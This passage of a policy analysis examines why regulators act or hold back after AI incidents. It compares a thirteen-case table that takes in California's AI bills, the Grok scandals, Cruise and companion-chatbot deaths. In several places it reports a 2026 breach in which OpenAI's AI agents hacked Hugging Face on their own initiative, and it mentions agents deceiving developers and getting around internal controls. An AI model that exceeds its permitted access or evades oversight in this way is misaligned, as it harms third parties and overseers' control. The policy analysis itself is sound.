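Officials need more expertise to decide when a suspended test can safely resume than to suspend it, because they have to judge whether the fix works. The NTSB found in November 2019 that Arizona still had no safety-focused process for approving tests of self-driving cars, and recommended that the state appoint a group of experts to review applications. Arizona's officials may have lacked the knowledge to set up such a process, or they may not have wanted one, since the state had attracted Uber partly because it regulated so lightly.

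A shortage of staff or data does not easily explain NHTSA's response to the 2016 Autopilot crash, because the agency had both and evidently still got the analysis wrong. It had engineers, undisputed authority and access to Tesla's data when it closed its investigation without finding a defect. It reported at the time that crashes had fallen by almost 40 percent, but that figure later proved unreliable. The consultancy Quality Control Systems sued to obtain the data and reported in 2019 that the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate was missing for most of the cars.

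After the Tempe crash, though, NHTSA did not lack information. The NTSB had done the technical work and recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that it evaluate them. At the time such assessments were voluntary, and NHTSA had no formal process for reviewing them. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that NHTSA wanted to advance the technology "without squelching innovation", and urged it to put safety first.

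## Political and commercial interests

If Landsberg was right, NHTSA held back because it wanted self-driving cars to succeed. This suggests a competing explanation to those based on jurisdiction, expertise and news coverage. Officials may know they could act but choose not to, because acting has serious downsides and its opponents are organised.

Regulation imposes costs on a few companies that are well aware of them, while its benefits are spread across millions of people who may never notice them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. An official who acts on an AI incident can therefore expect well-prepared opposition and little support.

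If political and commercial interests explain inaction, bills should lose their strongest provisions before becoming law. Officials should also change position when the politics change, even if their powers and staff stay the same. Both happened in California.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted audit on request, according to the bill's digest in Legiplex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

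OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing it, and Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Some technology executives called those concerns "science fiction".

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, although he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

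Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations.

### How SB 53 became narrower

An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written just before the final votes, lists changes that legislators had made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

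The change on the list that matters most for the Hugging Face breach is that legislators limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". If losses of control without injuries still counted, California would probably have had a much clearer basis for demanding a report on the breach. The high threshold that the emergency office cited in August 2026 was therefore at least partly a political choice made less than a year earlier.

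Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the narrower bill. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. But the committee's list does not show who asked for which change, and a legislator could have wanted a narrower definition to avoid too many trivial reports.

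### Would the vetoed bill have covered the breach?

Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the breach is plausible. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The developer would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. OpenAI could still have disputed that the breach increased that risk, as it could under SB 53's deception clause.

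It is less certain whether the bill would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against losses of control. An auditor might have noticed OpenAI's inadequate monitoring, but the first yearly audits would have covered 2026, so OpenAI might not have completed one by July. A kill switch would not have helped much, since Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

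There is also a reasonable case for the veto. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, a major developer backed it, and New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. A stricter law that the industry opposed might not have spread as easily. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

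Newsom's objection about model size is weaker here, because the breach came from the kind of large model that SB 1047 was written for. The breach does not refute his point about smaller models, but that point was a reason to add rules for them rather than to have none for large ones.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after taking responsibility for the breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development.

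OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not obviously agents that deceive their developer or break into the developer's own systems. However, OpenAI's separate proposal on security is meant to stop models from getting around internal controls.

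OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry, but it also had commercial reasons to ask California for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for safeguards gains if its competitors have to pay too. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might find the cost harder to absorb.

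These motives do not settle whether the proposal is good. If safeguards are expensive, a careful company is at a disadvantage against a careless one, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. A rule can also be stricter than safety requires because established companies want to keep new competitors out of the market. To judge the proposal, legislators would have to compare the cost of each requirement with the incidents it would prevent.

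### What California has done since the breach

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Technology trade associations had opposed SB 813, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both bills were introduced in 2025, before the breach, so it may have helped them pass but did not prompt them.

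On 18 September, Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had hacked other companies. It gave state officials until 16 November to advise on a kill switch, on auditors based inside AI companies, and on a definition of critical safety incidents that would include various kinds of loss of control. It also set a May 2027 deadline for publishing the criteria that SB 813's assessors must meet.

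More AI bills became law in California on 30 September. The measures described in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mostly concern workplaces, health care, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated material, and they do not lower SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents.

The advice arrived in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises it. The table compares the advice with the two earlier bills.

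| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own plans but must take reasonable care | Developers set and publish their own | The state sets a minimum |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit | Not required | Testing and verification during training, development and use |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Not required | Developer must have a plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
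| Incidents to report | Includes events that only increase risk | Mostly events that cause harm | A wider range |

None of these recommendations is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In late November, he said he was "ready to go" on new legislation but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). On 2 December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that he planned an order letting agencies prepare to carry out new AI laws before the laws pass.

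Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has moved in the same direction. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate for governor would commit to Newsom's measures. After winning the election and seeing Newsom's recommendations, Becerra promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

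### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could challenge any new California law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. That attempt also failed.

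In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The most detailed congressional proposal came in June from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*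 (2026).

Federal pre-emption would not necessarily reduce oversight, since SB 53 requires no audits. But a three-year freeze could stop California from fixing its definition of an incident, so the effect of pre-emption would depend heavily on the details of any federal replacement.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Congress has passed such a law, and SB 53 remains in force. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an agency's rule can sometimes override one, though only if Congress has given the agency that power.

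### What companies spend on influence

OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Spending on elections is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act.

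The other side also has funding. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Mission Local reports that Wiener's campaign for Congress has benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

None of these figures shows how much companies spent to change a particular bill. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but do not break down its spending by bill. The committee's list of amendments is better evidence of influence because it links specific changes to opponents' concerns.

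AI companies can influence governments without lobbying. Governments need people who understand frontier AI, and many of those people have worked for the companies or may hope to. For example, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office.

### When a company's fix is enough

Even without lobbying, a company can often reduce the pressure for official action by fixing the problem quickly. Once the danger seems to have passed, reporters move on and officials have less reason to issue an urgent order. A court may also be less willing to order a company to stop a practice it has already ended.

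Letting a quick fix spare a company an investigation is a good result if the fault was confined to one product, outsiders can check the repair, and nobody is left with an uncompensated loss. Microsoft's removal of Tay came close to meeting these conditions. Its limits on Sydney were less reassuring because the company began relaxing them within a week. Companies can also usually fix a fault faster than a regulator can act, and they would have less reason to do so if a quick fix never spared them an investigation.

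The Hugging Face breach fails at least the first condition. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI could repair its own test environment but not theirs, and only a public authority could require all three companies to meet the same standard.

### The case for restraint

A regulator can also hold back for good reasons. A vivid incident shows one way a system can fail, which may not be the most likely or most dangerous. For example, Britain's Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 within weeks of several widely reported attacks, banning certain types of dog. In 2018 a parliamentary committee found that the law was failing to protect the public adequately, in part because dogs of any breed can be dangerous.

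A law written around the Hugging Face breach might require elaborate controls on hacking tests while the next serious incident involves a biology tool or a hospital. Rules also tend to outlast the evidence behind them. A legislature that has just acted may not want to reopen the subject, and companies that have paid to comply may defend a bad rule because it burdens newer competitors. Developers spend money and staff time on compliance that they could have spent on safety problems the law does not mention.

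Waiting lets officials learn which incidents recur and which fixes work. California's experts applied this reasoning to the automation of AI research. They recommended that the state have the power to cap it if it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign AI Special Session wants a cap now, because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. The disagreement is mostly about how much warning there will be. The power to impose a cap later is enough if dangerous capabilities appear gradually, but the state may not use it in time if they appear within weeks.

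The case for restraint supports delaying binding rules, but it gives little support to a high reporting threshold, because anyone waiting for better evidence should want to hear about near misses. California's legislators reduced the evidence that SB 53 was supposed to produce when they limited reportable losses of control to those that hurt someone.

### How to tell restraint from incapacity

An agency's records should show whether it chose not to act or was unable to. If it chose not to act, there is usually a written decision by someone who could have decided otherwise, with the reasons and what would change them. If it was unable to act, the records show unanswered requests for data, vacant posts, missed deadlines and cases closed without findings.

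Newsom chose to veto SB 1047. He had the power to sign it, explained why he didn't, and asked experts what to do instead. His reversal in 2026 followed new evidence, which is consistent with principled restraint, but it also followed what *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes as growing public alarm. The veto alone is not enough to tell whether the evidence or the alarm mattered more.

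The emergency office's decision in August 2026 is harder to classify. A legal memo that examined the deception clause and rejected it would point to a considered judgement. A lack of staff able to assess whether the agents' behaviour increased catastrophic risk would point to incapacity. Messages from the governor's staff or the company urging a narrow reading would suggest political or commercial pressure. No such records are known to be public.

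Changes over time can help explain an agency's inaction when documents are missing. If an agency starts to act after it gets more engineers or clearer powers, it was probably unable to act before. If it has both and still does nothing, the cause is more likely to be restraint or pressure. Researchers could distinguish between these two by checking whether the agency applies its stated reasons equally to companies with and without political influence, and whether it keeps collecting evidence while it waits.

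## Comparing incidents that drew action with incidents that did not

Agencies seldom publish the records that would show why they did not act. Another way to test the explanations is to compare incidents that drew official action with incidents that did not, and see which explanations are consistent with both groups.

### How the comparison works

The comparison covers thirteen cases that made national or international news and have reasonably well-documented outcomes. The set deliberately includes both strong and weak responses. Seven cases come from earlier sections: Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Sydney, the 2016 Tesla crash, Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the fake Biden robocall, Italy's order against ChatGPT and the Hugging Face breach. The other six are two episodes involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI; a robotaxi crash in San Francisco; fake nude images at a New Jersey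 school; deaths linked to companion chatbots; and a New York City chatbot that gave unlawful advice.

Each case has a value for five factors:

- Legal authority is clear if a public body already had a power that plainly fitted the harm.
- A body was able to investigate if it had both the specialists and the legal access to find out why the system failed. "Not needed" marks cases where anyone could see what had gone wrong and officials could decide without knowing why.
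- Framing is the main tone of the early coverage.
- Victims are identifiable if journalists could describe particular people who suffered harm, even without naming them.
- Opposition is organised if companies, governments or lobby groups worked against an official response.

We count the days from when an incident became public to an authority's first formal step, such as an investigation, an order or a written demand. Meetings, statements of concern and requests that somebody else investigate do not count as formal steps.

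A set this small can refute a claim that some factor is necessary for action, because one counterexample is enough. But it can't be used to measure a factor's effect, because whoever selected the incidents set the balance of strong and weak responses. Suppose that authorities act on 100 of 1,000 publicized incidents, and that 60 percent of those 100 have identifiable victims, compared with 20 percent of the other 900. Authorities then act on 25 percent of incidents with identifiable victims (60 of 240). In a sample with equal numbers of incidents that drew action and incidents that did not, that share would be 75 percent.

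Hindsight can also affect the coding, because a law seems clearly applicable once someone has used it. The framing column is the weakest because nobody has systematically coded the early coverage of most of these cases.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network. In early July 2025, after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. Malay Mail (2025) reported that posts were removed on 8 July after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism.

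The fastest official act came on 9 July, when a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts. The court acted because the posts insulted Turkey's president, the founder of the republic and religious values, not because of antisemitism, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Turkish courts regularly block online content on such grounds, so the court could act without a new legal theory about AI.

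On the same day, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*). A Commission spokesman said the EU took the matter "extremely seriously" (The Times of Israel's *EU says taking Musk's AI chatbot's antisemitism extremely seriously*). Officials arranged a technical meeting, and a member of the European Parliament pressed for a formal inquiry (The Nightly's *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*).

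On 19 September, more than ten weeks after the antisemitic posts appeared, the Commission sent X written questions that covered them. It fined X €120 million that December, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data, as Politis' *'X' Rated* explains. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

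### Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then began asking Grok to undress photographs of real women and children, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*. The article cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than 8,000 an hour. Euronews (2026) gives a lower figure of about 6,700 an hour for early January.

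Authorities reacted within days. On 2 January, India's IT ministry ordered X to fix the problem and report back within 72 hours. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

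X's published risk reports suggest that it had not. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual DSA reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The scandal also produced a new EU law, partly because relevant legislation was already pending. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the images appeared, the Commission had proposed a package to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*). Members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Legislators and member states agreed on the ban in May, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls "global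 outrage" over Grok. The package became law in July, about six months after the scandal.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, unless the provider has built in adequate safeguards (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

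Enforcement has been slower. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect. Those sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The first day is too early to judge a ban, although providers had had four months to prepare.

Neither the British nor the EU investigation has led to a penalty for X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the British case as open, with no findings. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content after X fixed separate faults in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom also cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands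 scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The Commission's outcome is also pending, and Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to scale back DSA enforcement.

The two Grok episodes come fairly close to meeting the conditions for John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two cases that are alike in all respects but one. They involved the same company, product and platform, and largely the same law. The DSA applied both times, and X's British duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025. A lack of authority over X therefore cannot explain why the July posts drew a list of questions after ten weeks, while the images drew formal investigations in London and Brussels within four weeks.

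Several other things also changed between July and January, which weakens the comparison. The January images showed recognisable people, and sexual images of children are among the most clearly illegal kinds of online content. New images also kept appearing for over a week, whereas the worst of the July posts came down quickly. And regulators had already asked X about Grok in September, so in January they were dealing with a company whose chatbot had failed before.

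### Cruise's crash and permit suspension, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

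Early coverage mostly blamed the human driver, who had fled. Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, later said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

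NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 16 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing a risk to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report.

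Before the crash, the DMV had already asked Cruise in August to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. The missing video also made the October decision easier. A regulator that believes a company misled it can suspend the company's permit for that reason, without resolving the hard statistical question of whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

### The Westfield deepfakes, October 2023

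On 20 October 2023, Westfield High School in New Jersey told parents that students had used AI to make fake nude images of girls at the school. People could understand what had happened without a technical investigation, but it was unclear whether existing law covered fakes, because legislators had written the rules on intimate images with real photographs in mind. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, then 14, campaigned publicly with her mother for new laws.

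New Jersey's governor signed a law on 2 April 2025, 530 days after the school's message. It makes creating or sharing deceptive AI media for certain unlawful purposes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and it lets victims sue. In May 2025 President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the people shown. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A similar case at a Texas school did more than Westfield to inspire the federal bill, so the Act is better understood as a response to several incidents.

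The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Some digital rights groups warned that people would abuse the removal rule to censor lawful speech, but large technology companies, including Meta and Google, supported the bill.

### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His death became widely known that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Character.AI and other services 51 days later, in December. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it.

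In September, the Federal Trade Commission sent its orders to seven companies, and Garcia and Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing. On 13 October 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also regularly remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

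Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose other dangers. Technology companies had campaigned against it, and Newsom said the bill might keep teenagers from using such tools at all.

A federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's lawsuit in May 2025. In January 2026, before any verdict, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

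An earlier death drew much less official interest. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot but stayed anonymous, and she is not known to have sued. A Belgian minister called for clearer responsibility, but there is no sign of a formal investigation. The press treated the death seriously, so light coverage cannot explain the difference. But the weak response could also be partly because the man was an adult, or because his death was one of the first of its kind.

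### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. The news site The Markup reported on 29 March 2024 that the bot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but defended the chatbot as a pilot, and the city kept it online with stronger warnings.

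No regulator or court is known to have acted. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down, mainly to save money. That counts as level 1 on the scale because he acted as the system's owner rather than as an outside authority.

An unusual obstacle in this case was that the city departments that enforce wage and housing rules belonged to the same government that had given the bad advice. No victim came forward, either. An employee whose boss kept the tips would probably never have learned that a chatbot had approved it.

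### The thirteen cases side by side

| Incident | Clear legal authority | Body able to investigate | Dominant framing | Identifiable victims | Organised opposition | Level of response | Days to first official act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | No | Not needed | Curiosity | No | None known | 1 | No act known |
| Sydney, 2023 | No | Not needed | Curiosity and alarm | No | None known | 1 | No act known |
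| New York City's chatbot, 2024 | No | Not needed | Embarrassment | No | Yes, from the city | 1 | No act known |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Partly | Not needed | Outrage and mockery | No, mainly groups | Yes | 2 | 73 |
| Tesla crash, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Danger, driver blamed | Yes | Some | 3 | Before the news broke |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Danger | No, a company | Some | 3 | 18 |
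| Uber crash, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Danger | Yes | Little | 4 | 1 |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | Not needed | Technical fault | No | Little | 4 | 10 |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Accident, human driver blamed | Yes | Some | 4 | 14 |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Yes | Not needed | Wrongdoing | No | Little | 5 | 1 |
| Westfield deepfakes, 2023 | No | Not needed | Wrongdoing | Yes | Little | 5 | 530, to the state law |
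| Companion-chatbot deaths, 2024–25 | Partly | Partly | Wrongdoing | Yes | Yes | 5 | 51 |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Yes, on X | Partly | Wrongdoing | Yes | Yes | 5 | 2 |

The row on Grok's antisemitic posts leaves out the Turkish order, which concerned other posts. In the Westfield case, the police may have made inquiries long before the state law passed.

### Legal authority

Unclear jurisdiction explains differences in response speed well. In the six cases with clear authority, officials acted within two weeks or, in the Tesla case, before the public had heard of the crash. In the others, they took at least 18 days or did not act at all. Some of this pattern may come from how the cases were coded, because quick action makes authority look clear afterwards.

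An incident can still draw a strong response when no institution has clear authority to act. The Westfield incident fell into a gap in the law and led to new laws, but legislation is slow. California's companion-chatbot law came almost a year after Garcia sued, and New Jersey's deepfake law took about a year and a half. The EU's ban came faster, but lawmakers could add it to a bill already under way.

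Clear authority is not sufficient either, as the Tesla crash had already shown.

### The ability to investigate

If a lack of expertise were the main obstacle, authorities should act more often when anyone can see the failure. Anyone could see it in seven of the thirteen cases, yet four of those seven went no further than level 2. New York's chatbot is a clear example, since any employment lawyer could have confirmed that its advice on tips was wrong.

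Officials also did not need to understand how Grok works to block it or to ban nudification tools. Expertise and access to evidence may matter more for finishing a case. Ofcom has been investigating X for almost eleven months without reaching a provisional decision. But due process also takes time, since Ofcom must give the company a full opportunity to respond before reaching a final decision, and the public record does not show how much each factor contributed to the delay.

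### Framing

At first sight, the way coverage framed an incident matches the strength of the response almost perfectly. Coverage treated four incidents at least partly as a spectacle or an embarrassment: Tay, Sydney, New York's chatbot and Grok's antisemitic posts. These four also drew the weakest responses.

But none of the four cases had clear legal authority or identifiable injured people, so the same pattern would appear even if framing had no effect. The Cruise and Italian cases are more informative because officials took binding action even though early coverage had not presented the company as a wrongdoer. Cruise's regulators had their own contact with the company and eventually the full video, and Italy's authority could examine directly how OpenAI handled personal data. Serious coverage may therefore matter most where officials have no other source of information, although the Belgian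 death suggests that it is not enough by itself.

### Organised opposition

Opposition did not prevent action on companion chatbots or Grok's images. Opposition is also hard to code fairly, because companies have little reason to lobby until somebody proposes a rule. For example, there was no proposed response to Tay for anyone to oppose.

The effect of industry opposition is easier to see in what a response contains than in whether one happens. California passed a law on companion chatbots, but a stricter bill failed. The U.S. federal law on deepfakes mostly punishes people who publish the images and requires platforms to take them down, which large technology companies could accept. The EU's ban puts duties on the makers of nudification tools, and most of the leading sites appear to have ignored it so far.

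### Severity and identifiable victims

A simpler explanation is that authorities act when the harm is serious and they can see who suffered it. All six cases with identifiable victims reached at least a formal investigation, and five went further. The seven cases without identifiable victims range from level 1 to level 5. An identifiable victim is not necessary when an existing law fits the case well, as the robocall and Italy's order against ChatGPT show.

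Severity alone explains less well which incidents drew action, at least if it means physical harm. One death led to an investigation that found no defect in Tesla's system, while fake images that caused no deaths led to new laws on two continents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) rated ten incidents on a five-level severity scale. Neither the Grok deepfakes nor the psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any category, although regulators clearly treated both as severe. Scales of this kind do not account well for distress, dependence or loss of dignity.

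One could broaden the definition of severity until it matched what officials did, but the explanation would then be circular.

Scale alone also does not predict the response. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single Grok image might rate only 2 or 3, and that the pattern across millions of them makes the case severe. There were far fewer Westfield images, but they also led to legislation. Both cases involved people whom others could recognise.

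Psychologists have long argued that one person's story moves people more than a statistic does, but a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found that the average effect on donations is small. Sympathy is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason incidents with identifiable victims draw action. Victims and bereaved relatives can also sue, testify before a legislature or go back to reporters when attention fades, and families did all of this over companion chatbots. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for a mental health crisis, a far larger group with no obvious plaintiff.

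Cases outside the set suggest that this pattern is not a rule. The man in Chicago who spent nearly a year in jail was easy to identify and suffered serious harm, but Richards and colleagues found no tagged response to his case. He was a murder suspect, and the police and prosecutors were using the technology against him. Who the victim is and whom a response would embarrass may matter as much as whether journalists can describe a victim.

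### Factors that occur together

The thirteen cases divide fairly neatly by whether they involved clear legal authority and an identifiable victim. The four cases with both reached levels 3 to 5. Regulators acted within days in the two cases with clear authority but no identifiable victim, the robocall and Italy's order against ChatGPT. The two cases with victims but no clear authority, Westfield and the companion-chatbot deaths, both ended in new legislation. The five cases with neither stayed at level 3 or below.

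Two yes-or-no factors chosen after looking at the outcomes will often fit thirteen cases well, so this pattern needs testing on incidents that were not used to find it. The factors are also not independent, because legislatures tend to write laws about harms that have already had victims. A case with an injured person is therefore more likely to fall under an existing power.

None of the thirteen cases combines a clear injury, a regulator with obvious power to act, and coverage that treated the incident as a joke, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the coverage from the effects of the other two factors.

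## Who should report, and what

Officials learned of several of the thirteen incidents only because a reporter, a victim or the company involved made them public. A reporting system like the one aviation has had for half a century would let officials learn of failures that never become news, including near misses.

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangers in confidence.

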